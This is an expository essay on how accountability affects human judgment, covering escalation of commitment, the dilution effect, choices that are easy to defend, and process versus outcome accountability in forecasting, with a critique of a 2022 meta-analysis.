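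The evidence for inner conflict is more mixed. Bazerman (1984) found that signs of dissonance varied with personal responsibility, as the explanation requires. These signs also accounted for a substantial part of the variation in how much individuals invested, beyond the effect of the experimental conditions. This could be because discomfort drives people to invest, or because people who strongly favoured a project both invested more in it and felt worse about its failure. McCain mentions two further problems. Some people in escalation experiments treat the task as a problem to solve, which leaves little room for self-justification. And in one study, Staw himself preferred a different explanation, reactance, which is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom.

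Encoding is the most convincing explanation for why late notice of accountability did not help, since people had no stated position to protect. Much less is known about encoding's role in escalation. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, observed that researchers knew little about whether people in these situations look for and interpret information in a biased way.

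I think different explanations apply at different stages. Encoding probably biases a person's judgment while she is reading, before she has told anyone what she thinks. Concern for her image becomes important once other people know her position. Inner conflict may add to both effects, but the experiments give less support for it, particularly when the commitment is small.

### A doctor with a provisional diagnosis

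Real decisions don't always fit these stages. Suppose a doctor examines a patient with chest pain, writes "probable muscle strain" in the notes and orders a blood test. An hour later, before the result comes back, she learns that a committee will review the case.

She learned after the examination, but before the blood test, that she would have to justify her judgment. A simple rule that accountability helps before a decision but not afterward doesn't clearly apply to her, because she has already made a decision of a kind and still has another to make.

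The experiments suggest that the news of the review will do little to correct how she interpreted the examination. If the patient mentioned moving furniture and she took that to explain the pain, she may remember the furniture and forget that the pain began the day before. She could read the blood test more carefully, since she now expects to explain her reading of it, but she will already have a diagnosis in mind.

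Having a diagnosis in mind may be enough to bias how a doctor reads new evidence, even if she would happily change it. According to INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), a press release about research by J. Edward Russo and colleagues, auditors and salespeople who were still making a decision distorted new information to favour whichever option was currently ahead. Accountability reduced the distortion slightly among the salespeople but not among the auditors. Doctors may differ from both groups, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from telling them that their decisions will be reviewed.

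How committed she is depends on what she has done with the diagnosis. If "probable" is a private note, she can change it without embarrassment. If she also knows that the head of the committee suspects a heart problem, she may conform by moving towards his view. If she doesn't know what the committee thinks, she has some reason to look for objections to her own diagnosis. But if she has told the patient that there is nothing to worry about and sent him home, changing her mind means admitting a possibly dangerous mistake. She is then more likely to look for reasons why muscle strain was a sensible diagnosis, even if she knows that the committee disagrees.

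A diagnosis recorded as provisional can still be hard to retract. Even a doctor who is entirely willing to retract it can misread the next test because of it.

The possible remedies depend on the cause. If the problem is encoding, the doctor should go back to the original observations, or a colleague should read them before hearing her diagnosis. If she is protecting her image, it would help to make revision a normal part of the record, for example by having every doctor list two or three possible diagnoses and the findings that would rule each one out. If she can't admit the mistake even to herself, a colleague who had no part in the first diagnosis may need to make the next decision. These remedies are inferences from experiments on students, online participants, auditors and salespeople, and none tested the remedies on doctors.

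Telling doctors before they see a patient that any case may be reviewed would be the simplest approach, but it may add little because many already know this. Judges and executives who make one reviewable decision after another are in the same position. A doctor who has known about the review system for years can still commit to a diagnosis within the first five minutes of an appointment. Timing is also only part of what makes accountability useful. Tetlock told Beck that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias, and that most forms do not improve judgment.

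## Which biases does accountability reduce or worsen?

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy, take an interest in how people reached their judgments, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

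The social contingency model explains why the timing and the unknown views matter. The other conditions affect which answers the audience would accept. The manager can expect a hiring panel that understands the job to notice a weak reason, but a panel that knows nothing about the job might accept anything plausible. If the panel only wants someone in the post by Friday, she has little reason to look for objections to her choice, because nobody will raise them.

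She may also think the panel has no business reviewing her choice. Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, quotes the review's warning that people who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task. The first reaction resembles defensive bolstering, but the manager could have it without having taken a position on any candidate, because she would be resisting the panel rather than protecting an earlier choice. Tetlock told Beck that accountability makes people think more carefully only if they respect the audience.

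Even under the best conditions, careful thought improves a judgment only if a lack of careful thought was the problem. According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability reduces a bias that comes from too little effort or attention, provided that people already know how to do better. It has no effect if they lack the necessary knowledge, such as a principle of statistics. It makes a bias worse if extra thought leads people to use information they should have ignored, or if the biased option is easier to defend.

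### Too little effort

Overconfidence is one bias that more effort can reduce. In their personality prediction task, Tetlock and Kim also asked participants how confident they were in the answers they predicted. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves were more accurate, and their confidence better matched their accuracy.

The task required no special training. If a test-taker says that she loves parties and later says that she prefers to spend her evenings alone, a hasty reader might decide from the first answer that she is outgoing and ignore the second. A more careful reader would notice the inconsistency and be less sure how she answered the other questions. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, reported that more complex thinking helped to explain the improvements in both accuracy and confidence.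 The same explanation fits the experiments on first impressions and on judging an essay writer's sincerity, since participants in both had the facts they needed and only had to pay attention to them.

Greater effort does not always produce both benefits. In the study of clinical predictions, only confidence improved, and only under some conditions. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports that having to justify their process only lowered people's confidence on a task that required weighing and combining information. The researchers had thought it might improve accuracy.

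Lower confidence improves judgment only in people who were too confident. If someone has good grounds for a firm prediction, extra doubt makes her judgment worse.

### Missing knowledge

People often neglect base rates, ignoring how common something is when they interpret evidence about a particular case. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 job applicants have forged degrees. A screening check flags 9 of these 10, but it also flags 10 per cent of the 990 honest applicants, or 99 people. Only 9 of the 108 flagged applicants, or about 8 per cent, have forged degrees.

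A manager who neglects the base rate may be about 90 per cent sure that a flagged applicant is a forger, because the check catches 90 per cent of forgers. If she expects to explain her judgment to a panel, she might spend an hour reading about the check's accuracy and become more convinced. To get the right answer, she has to know that the number of honest applicants matters. People who are good with numbers make this error less often, which is consistent with it coming from a lack of knowledge.

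*An Experientially Derived Base-Rate Error in Humans* tested whether motivation alone would reduce base-rate errors. Students saw a sample and, after a delay, chose between two colours. The researchers varied how often each colour was correct overall and how reliably the sample predicted the correct choice. In the first experiment, the students ignored the overall frequencies and so made worse choices than they could have. In the second, the researchers tried to increase students' motivation, but this did not significantly reduce the error.

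This is indirect evidence about accountability, because a person can be motivated without having to justify anything. The students were also learning from experience rather than working through a word problem, so they may have lacked something other than a formula. But the evidence suggests that wanting to do well is not enough. An organisation whose managers misread screening checks should probably teach them to count the false alarms before it sets up a panel to question them.

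### Choices that are easy to defend

Accountability can also push people towards an option because there is an obvious argument for it. Suppose the manager is choosing between Anna, who has ten years of experience and scored 60 on a skills test, and Ben, who has five years and scored 80. The manager is unsure how to weigh experience against test scores.

Now Carl applies, with nine years of experience and a score of 55. He is worse than Anna on both measures, but he has more experience than Ben and a lower score. Carl has no realistic chance, but his application makes Anna look better because the manager can now say that she clearly beats another candidate. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. If the extra applicant is instead Dora, who has fifteen years of experience and a score of 40, Anna becomes the middle option, and the manager may choose her as a sensible balance, which is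 called the compromise effect.

Both effects are hard to reconcile with a stable preference. The manager learns nothing new about Anna or Ben from Carl's or Dora's application, so if she preferred Ben to Anna before, she should still prefer him.

In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option supported by the best reasons. In his research on consumers choosing between brands, a brand tended to gain share when it became the compromise option. The attraction and compromise effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. People who chose the compromise brand, or the brand that clearly beat another, also tended to make more elaborate and difficult decisions, so they were not simply taking a shortcut.

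Choosing a defensible option differs from conformity. The manager can justify choosing a balanced candidate without knowing whether the panel prefers experience or test scores. If she knew that the panel preferred experience, she could conform by choosing Dora. *Do the Right Thing* describes a case closer to conformity, in a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff of real advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead the staff to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to.

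The status quo can also be easy to defend. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's expected benefits, its risk of side effects, and whether it was already on the market. People were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable for the decision.

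When a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would have saved many more lives than it took. They also thought about the problem in more integratively complex ways, so accountability would have looked like an improvement if judged by complexity scores alone.

Tetlock and Boettger attributed the result to both loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and the wish to avoid blame. An official who approves a drug may have to face the families of patients it killed. If she rejects it, the patients it would have saved may never find out that they could have lived. Keeping the drug off the market is therefore safer for her, even if it is worse for patients overall.

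Whether reluctance to approve the drug counts as a bias depends on what one thinks the official's job is. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledged that a choice can look irrational in one ethical or political framework and reasonable in another. For example, someone who believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one could reject the drug on principle. That belief doesn't easily explain why people became more reluctant when they had to justify themselves, unless accountability also reminded them of the principle. An audience could try to reduce the effect by requiring officials to justify a delay as carefully as an approval.

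In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list other harmful effects that researchers have found. Accountability can make people avoid options whose odds they don't know and make them more susceptible to arguments that are plausible but wrong.

### The dilution effect

The most detailed evidence that careful thought can make a judgment worse comes from research on the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken a prediction that people would otherwise base on a relevant one. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the effect in 1981 and attributed it to people's habit of judging how closely a person resembles a typical example. A student who studies three hours a week resembles the typical student with poor grades. If people also learn that he plays tennis and keeps plants, he resembles that type less closely, although neither fact helps predict his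 grades.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested whether accountability would make dilution worse. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade point average of a student called Robert, and told them that the average at their university was about 3.0. Some learned that Robert studied 31 hours a week and others that he studied 3. Some learned nothing else about him, while others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated one person for longer than two months.

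Others instead received more relevant facts, which either supported the first fact (Robert was hard-working and also enjoyed intellectual activities) or contradicted it (Robert was hard-working but found most of his courses boring).

The same participants also estimated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser. Some read that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a local school. The irrelevant facts included that he had an IQ of 110, had injured his back skiing and liked to tell jokes. Participants answered on an 11-point scale, where 6 meant that David was no more or less likely than anyone else to be an abuser.

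Half the participants knew before reading anything that an interviewer would later ask about the kinds of information they had used, and they signed a form allowing a recording. The experimenters promised the others complete confidentiality. Everyone then had five minutes to write down their thoughts before making a prediction.

The study had sixteen groups of ten people, one for each combination of two levels of accountability, two directions for the first fact (favourable or unfavourable) and four sets of information. The direction made little difference to how far the predictions were from the average, so the researchers combined the favourable and unfavourable groups. Each number in the table is the mean distance from the average for twenty people.

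| Information | Robert's grade, not accountable | Robert's grade, accountable | David's risk, not accountable | David's risk, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original relevant evidence only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Contradictory evidence added | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting evidence added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

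The irrelevant facts reduced the gap between the predicted grade and the average by 45 per cent among unaccountable participants and by 82 per cent among accountable ones. Accountable participants who knew only the relevant fact, that Robert studied 31 hours a week, predicted a grade of roughly 3.6. Those who also knew about his tennis and his cheerfulness nearly stopped using his study time and predicted roughly 3.1.

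The results for David were similar. Irrelevant facts reduced the distance from the midpoint by 38 per cent among unaccountable participants and by 82 per cent among accountable ones. Accountability made a statistically significant difference for both predictions, but the two results are not independent replications because the same people made both predictions.

### Why caution does not explain it

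People who expect an interview might avoid risky predictions. A prediction close to the average is rarely far wrong, so accountable participants might have moved towards the average whatever they had read.

If so, accountable participants should also have made more moderate predictions when they had only the original evidence, or when the additional evidence supported it. But with the original evidence alone, their predictions were about as far from the average as those of unaccountable participants, and with supporting evidence their predictions were more extreme. For David, this difference was one point on the scale (3.65 against 2.65) and statistically significant. Tetlock and Boettger tested the responses to supporting and contradictory evidence together for Robert and found that accountable people responded more strongly, though the result was right at the conventional threshold for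 significance.

Accountable people therefore seem to have made more use of whatever evidence they were given, good or bad.

Accountable participants also became worse at telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. When unaccountable participants read contradictory evidence about David, their predictions fell almost to the midpoint, while irrelevant facts left them 1.45 points away. Accountable participants ended up close to the midpoint in both cases (0.25 and 0.45 points away). They treated irrelevant facts, such as a skiing injury and a fondness for jokes, almost as if they were evidence against their first impression.

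The thoughts participants wrote down suggest how this happened. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which might harm his grades. Another decided that he was superficial because he was cheerful. A third reasoned that someone who plays sports must have plenty of energy, which should help him academically. Each inference is possible, but an ordinary reader would probably not have bothered to make it.

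Integrative complexity followed a similar pattern. Accountability made participants' thinking more complex when irrelevant facts were added to the original evidence about Robert (2.10 against 1.50 for the unaccountable group), presumably because they then had something to elaborate on, but not when they saw the original evidence alone (1.35 against 1.40). Among participants given irrelevant facts, more complex thinkers made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −.46 for each scenario). Among those given supporting evidence, more complex thinkers tended to make more extreme predictions, though this tendency was not reliable by itself.

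Complexity explains only part of the effect. When the researchers adjusted for it statistically, accountability still increased dilution for Robert, while the result for David fell just short of significance. Among unaccountable participants, complexity was only weakly related to dilution. The ordinary dilution effect may therefore have a different cause, such as the judgments of resemblance that Nisbett and his colleagues described. Strained interpretations may then add to it when people expect an interview.

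This experiment also suggests that Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for self-critical thought do not always improve judgment. Participants were told early that they would be accountable, did not know the interviewer's views and had no earlier position to defend. They thought in more complex ways, consistent with the social contingency model, but their predictions got worse.

### Were the participants making a mistake?

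A fact is statistically irrelevant to a prediction if knowing it makes no difference once the other facts are known. Suppose that among students who study 31 hours a week, tennis players and non-players have the same average grades. If Robert studies 31 hours a week, learning that he plays tennis should not change the prediction of his grades.

Tetlock and Boettger counted a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80 per cent of a separate group of students judged it to have no predictive value. A second group confirmed that the chosen facts were still uninformative when presented together. A third confirmed that the facts didn't suggest an average grade or an average risk, which would have justified predicting one.

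These checks show which facts students considered irrelevant. Nobody compared the predictions with real grades, so the experiment can't show that diluted predictions were less accurate. If students overestimate how much studying affects grades, irrelevant facts could have made their predictions more accurate, even though those facts gave them no good reason to change their predictions.

A more fundamental objection is that participants had good reason to think the facts were relevant, because somebody had chosen to mention them. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people in conversation normally expect each other to say only what is relevant. If a colleague asks for help predicting a student's grades and mentions that he has never dated anyone for longer than two months, it is reasonable to wonder why she brought it up. Accountable participants had even more reason to look for a connection,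 because they expected to be interviewed about the information they had used.

Tetlock and Boettger raised this objection themselves in 1989. They had told participants that the information might not be useful and that they could simply predict the average, but this may not have been enough to overcome the usual expectation that information people are given is relevant. In 1996 Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger favoured the view that dilution is partly a judgmental bias and partly a conversational convention.

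Other researchers have disagreed about how much conversational conventions contribute to dilution. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found that dilution did not occur when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support for this explanation at best. Neither his own experiment with 224 people nor a meta-analysis of the available studies supported it. In the experiment, dilution occurred only among people with a strong personal need for structure. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original research and pointed out limitations in Kemmelmeier's alternative explanation.

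Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers’ Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant information weakened consumers' belief that a product would provide a benefit, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. This suggests that people don't dilute their judgments only because they assume that every fact is relevant.

In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) tried to make the facts come from witnesses rather than from the experimenter. Participants recruited online read about a man on trial in Paris for a fatal assault and rated how likely he was to be guilty, in effect on a scale from 0 to 100. When a reliable witness testified that the defendant had repeatedly threatened the victim, the average rating rose by 7.4 points. When another witness added that the defendant walked with long strides and liked bright clothes, it fell by 1.4 points.

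The witness who talked about the defendant's clothes was also unreliable, which may have separately weakened the case. In a follow-up study by Madsen and colleagues, people expected the irrelevant testimony to affect a jury when it came from an unreliable witness, but not when it came from a reliable one. Participants may also still have assumed that the researchers had a reason to mention the clothes in the trial summary.

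The evidence suggests that conversational convention contributes to dilution but does not fully explain it. It is less clear how much convention contributes to the additional dilution among accountable people, because most of these studies did not vary accountability. Someone preparing for an interview has a stronger motive both to work out what the interviewer meant by mentioning tennis and to fit every detail into a coherent story.

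### Auditors

Auditing is a useful test of both explanations because auditors read files full of details irrelevant to whether the accounts are correct, and they can't assume that a client provided each document to be helpful. Kemmelmeier cited dilution in auditing as a reason to doubt the conversational explanation, since an auditor may even have to assume that the client is being deceptive.

Two studies in 1997 tested whether accountability makes dilution worse among auditors, and neither found that it does. In *The Influence of Time Pressure and Accountability on Auditors' Processing of Nondiagnostic Information*, Glover found that irrelevant evidence weakened auditors' judgments, but accountability did not increase the effect. Time pressure reduced the effect, perhaps because it left auditors less time to find meaning in irrelevant details.

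Hoffman and Patton, in *Accountability, the Dilution Effect, and Conservatism in Auditors' Fraud Judgments*, also found a dilution effect that accountability did not increase. But accountable auditors were more conservative, rating the risk of fraud higher. This caution differs from the fence-sitting that Tetlock and Boettger had ruled out, because the auditors moved towards the error that is easier to defend. An auditor who investigates an honest client wastes time and money, whereas one who misses a fraud may have to explain herself in court.

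Auditors may have differed from students because they are used to having their work reviewed. Auditors in the unaccountable groups may have prepared as if someone would question them anyway, so making others accountable would have had little added effect. Professional experience may also teach people to give little weight to a client's hobbies, although it did not eliminate dilution. It would be risky to assume that the students' results apply to professionals until other researchers find that accountability increases dilution among them too.

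Telling people to be more selective does not seem to prevent dilution. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, reported three experiments with 259 people in total. Instructions to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information did not reduce dilution, which disappeared only when participants actively removed the irrelevant facts before making their judgment. A hiring manager could do the same by crossing out hobbies before she compares applicants, or a colleague could remove them before she sees the applications. Either way, someone has to decide what is irrelevant before the manager starts preparing her explanation, because once she has started, she may find a reason to treat a hobby as relevant.

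## Is it better to answer for the process or the outcome?

Suppose a government forecaster says in September that a ceasefire has a 75 per cent chance of lasting until the end of the year, and it collapses in November. Under process accountability, her supervisors would judge how she arrived at 75 per cent, whatever the result. They might ask whether she checked how often similar ceasefires had held, which reports she read, and whether she changed her estimate as news came in. Under outcome accountability, they would compare her estimates with what happened and leave the method to her. A hybrid system gives some weight to each.

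One collapse doesn't show that her estimate was wrong, because events with a 75 per cent chance fail to happen a quarter of the time. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe how supporters of process accountability build on this point. They argue that it is unfair and inefficient to hold people responsible for results they can't control, since this rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that pressure to deliver leads people to find ways of controlling what had seemed uncontrollable, while someone who answers only for her method can excuse any failure by saying that she followed it. (Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they decide whether to reward a model's reasoning or only its final answer.)

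### The early case for process

Most of the early experiments favoured process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992) studied sunk costs, which are money that people have already spent and can't recover, so it shouldn't influence their next decision. They gave people bad news about an earlier investment and compared six ways of discouraging them from putting more money into it.

In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix report that one group, which expected evaluators to look at how effective its decision process was, put less money into a failing investment. Another group, which expected evaluators to look at how effective its initial investment had been, tended to put in more.

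Another group wrote out the pros and cons of each option, which did not help, so process accountability probably did more than make people think harder. It may have relieved them of the need to prove their first decision right.

The outcome group was unusual because its members answered for a decision they had already made, which gave them the motive for self-justification that Staw had described. If evaluators had planned to judge the return on the next investment instead, the group would have had a reason to stop. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against outcome accountability in general.

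The result may also be unreliable. In the failed replication that FORRT lists, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They then ran a second experiment with more people and a stronger manipulation, and again found no effect.

In the other study that researchers often cite for process accountability, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people make probability judgments about other people's attitudes. According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability improved calibration, meaning that people's confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

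Psychologists have proposed that outcome accountability causes too much stress. A person who answers for results she only partly controls may become so anxious that her thinking becomes rigid. If she answers for her method instead, she knows she will be safe as long as she can defend it.

Outcome accountability also gives people no guidance. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) quotes a passage in which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants to hit the ball and doesn't learn how from the shout. Process accountability directs attention to the evidence, because a forecaster who expects someone to ask which reports she read has a reason to read them. The same argument comes up in health care, where managers who learn that staff often skip hand-washing know what to change,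 but can't work that out from a high infection rate alone.

Answering for the process may also affect how people react to luck. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock compared people who answered for their decision process with people who answered only for results. The first group's reactions depended more on whether a win or loss had been clear or close. An investor who answers for the process might re-examine a gamble that barely paid off, whereas one who answers only for profits might count it as a success.

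### An uneven comparison

Patil and colleagues doubted that these experiments had compared the two kinds of accountability fairly. In most of the experiments, people in the process group did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, while people in the outcome group often knew how their answers would be judged, such as by how close they came to a statistical model's predictions or to experts' judgments.

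The process group was therefore in a similar position to people who face an audience with unknown views. The social contingency model predicts that people in that position will criticise their own reasoning before the audience can. The benefits may therefore have come from not knowing the standard, and an organisation that publishes its approved procedure might lose them.

The process groups may also have felt that the experimenters respected them more. They usually expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which could suggest that their thinking was worth hearing. Several outcome groups, including Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's, expected no interview, only the chance of a bonus for good results. Patil and colleagues pointed out that people who feel distrusted tend to become less creative and less cooperative. To test whether feeling respected matters here, an experimenter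 would have to vary how respectfully people are treated independently of what they answer for.

Chang and colleagues added that most of the experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks, in which good practice fairly reliably produced good results. Participants had little opportunity to learn from their results, and outcome accountability might help most when people can do so.

### The advantage depends on the task

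De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, challenged the view that process accountability is always better. In their three studies, people made a prediction from several cues, such as predicting a phone's popularity from its features.

In an elemental task, each cue contributes separately, so a person can work out the value of each one and add them up. For example, long battery life might always add ten points to a phone's popularity, and a good camera might always add five. In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on another. Long battery life might add ten points to a phone with a large screen and nothing to a phone with a small one.

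Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but not in the configural ones. The researchers think this is because process accountability improves analytical thinking, in which people work out what each cue contributes. Such thinking helps less when the cues have to be considered together.

Patil and colleagues reported that outcome accountability improved performance on the configural tasks, whereas de Langhe and colleagues claimed in their abstract only that the advantage of process accountability disappeared.

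Having to justify a procedure can also make people prefer options that are easy to defend. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which process accountability made people more susceptible to the attraction effect. This is the bias that could lead the hiring manager to favour Anna once Carl had applied.

Outcome accountability can encourage people to look for better methods. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who were accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a rule that usually worked and that the experimenters had explained to them. Patil and colleagues considered this a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. But abandoning such a rule is an improvement only if the replacement works more often.

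### Ten months of forecasting

Chang and colleagues gave people much more time to learn. They ran their experiment in the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. They answered with probabilities, which they could explain in writing and update until the question closed.

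The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. All took a 90-minute course that taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened, to adjust their forecasts as news came in, and to review their mistakes.

People in the outcome group knew that only their accuracy would count. People in the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured diligence by counting their forecasts per question, links in their explanations, clicks on news stories, and longer comments. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course. The hybrid group's evaluation gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

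The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which squares the error on each possible answer and adds up the results. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). If a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The last column of the table shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on a yes-or-no question to earn each score. The first two groups joined the tournament separately from the other three.

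| Group | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No accountability | 0.411 | 55% |
| Outcome, recruited separately | 0.282 | 62% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |

Outcome accountability beat no accountability by 0.49 standard deviations and process accountability by 0.23. Hybrid accountability beat process accountability by 0.15. All three differences were statistically significant.

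The comparison with the unaccountable group is the least trustworthy. That group's members joined through press coverage of the tournament and faced fewer entry requirements than people in the main experiment. One passage in the paper describes random assignment between this group and the separately recruited outcome group, but another describes assignment to the unaccountable group as not random.

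The unaccountable forecasters also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably didn't matter much, because another group of outcome-accountable forecasters without training scored 0.269, about the same as those with it. The lack of feedback might have mattered, because people who never find out how accurate they are have little chance to improve, whether or not they have to answer to anyone.

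### Why the gap grew

The researchers assigned people to process or outcome accountability at random, which makes the comparison between the two stronger. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, and the outcome group did better on later ones. The researchers had expected the outcome group to do better later, but they had also expected process accountability to help more at first by protecting inexperienced forecasters from common mistakes.

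For the averaged forecasts, the gap also grew as a question's closing date approached. This may have been because people who answered for accuracy became better at adjusting to news, but the analysis didn't test that explanation directly.

Averaged over the season, individual forecasters accountable for process scored only 0.018 worse than those accountable for outcomes, roughly the difference between giving a 75 per cent and a 77 per cent chance to an event that happens. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant on a second measure that did not square the errors. An intelligence agency that pools hundreds of forecasts has more to gain from outcome accountability than a manager choosing between two individual forecasters does.

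Feedback could also explain much of the gap. Outcome and hybrid forecasters, the two groups that forecast best, received Brier scores as questions closed, along with a ranking. Process forecasters learned what had happened but did not receive a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. To separate the effect of feedback from that of accountability, researchers could give process-accountable forecasters regular accuracy scores that don't count towards their evaluation.

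Uneven dropout also complicates the comparison. Among people who worked alone, 86 per cent of the outcome group stayed in the tournament, compared with 78 per cent of the process group. The study understates the advantage of outcome accountability if the process group lost mostly its weaker forecasters, and overstates it if the group lost mostly strong forecasters who disliked being rated.

Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. When other forecasters read an explanation by someone in the process group, they changed their own forecast 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for the hybrid group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. About 85 per cent of these changes made the forecast more accurate, whichever group the explanation came from.

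The explanations from the process group were therefore more persuasive, but readers who changed their minds gained no more from them than from the other explanations. This is to be expected, because the process group was rewarded for explanations that readers found useful and also received examples of good ones. An organisation could probably get some of the same benefit by rewarding clear explanations directly.

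### What the 2022 meta-analysis adds

In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici pooled nine experiments from seven papers that compared the two kinds of accountability directly. The pooled difference was −0.09 standard deviations, where a negative number means better performance under outcome accountability. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 0.03, which includes zero, so there was no reliable difference overall.

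When they divided the experiments by task complexity, they found large differences in opposite directions. Outcome accountability was better in the six experiments with complex tasks (−0.48, interval −0.62 to −0.33), and process accountability was better in the three with simple tasks (0.96, interval 0.72 to 1.20). They suggested that complex tasks already use up most of a person's mental capacity, so having to attend to the process as well overloads them.

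Chang and colleagues had a different explanation, that results can teach people things the guidelines leave out. Process-accountable forecasters kept up with the outcome group at first and fell behind later, which fits this explanation better than overload. If overload were the main problem, they should have struggled most at the beginning, when the task was new.

The meta-analysis is a weak basis for a general rule. The results of its nine experiments varied greatly, and an estimated 96 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Dividing the experiments by task complexity left most of this variation unexplained, since the figure was still 92 per cent for complex tasks and 84 per cent for simple ones. The confidence intervals are also much too narrow, because they are about as wide as they would be if the results differed only by chance.

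The classification of tasks is also questionable. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity. The paper describes the cut-off between simple and complex as a mean score, but its table applies it to the sum of the three ratings. No task received more than 1 on any aspect, so none would have counted as complex if the authors had averaged the ratings. Thinking up ideas for a new product received 0 on all three aspects, although many people would consider it open-ended and demanding. The table also lists de Langhe and colleagues only once, under complex tasks, so the meta-analysis loses the contrast between simple and complex tasks that was the point of their paper.

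The table also has mistakes in the group sizes. For Chang and colleagues, it lists 207 people in the outcome group and 215 in the process group, but these numbers are reversed for those working alone. It repeats 207 and 215 for the second of two experiments by Davis and colleagues, whose first experiment had 44 and 46, which is probably a copying error. For another study, it lists 80 people in one group and none in the other. The rows add up to 1,362 participants, but the paper reports 1,080.

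These errors could matter because larger experiments count for more in a pooled average. The overall confidence interval is about as wide as expected for 1,080 people, so the mistakes may be only in the table. Readers would need the original calculations to be sure.

The meta-analysis also excludes Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because their paper did not report the necessary means and standard deviations. Its nine studies include neither Simonson and Staw's experiment nor the failed replication, so it can't settle the dispute about sunk costs.

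### How process accountability turns into box-ticking

Laboratory participants who expect a vague question about their reasoning have to guess what a good answer would be, whereas employees often know exactly what their organisation wants because it has given them a checklist. Patil and colleagues argued that employees can then use the acceptability heuristic and follow the approved method whether or not it suits the case. Employees who do this are conforming to an audience whose views they know, but they adopt its procedure rather than its opinion.

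Suppose the ceasefire forecaster's agency requires analysts to cite five past cases. She finds only two that resemble the current conflict, but she adds three poor matches because a reviewer will count the cases. The extra cases make her file look better but may make her forecast worse. If the ceasefire collapses, she can say she followed the rules. The more often this excuse works, the less reason anyone has to question the requirement, so the agency may keep it long after it has stopped being useful.

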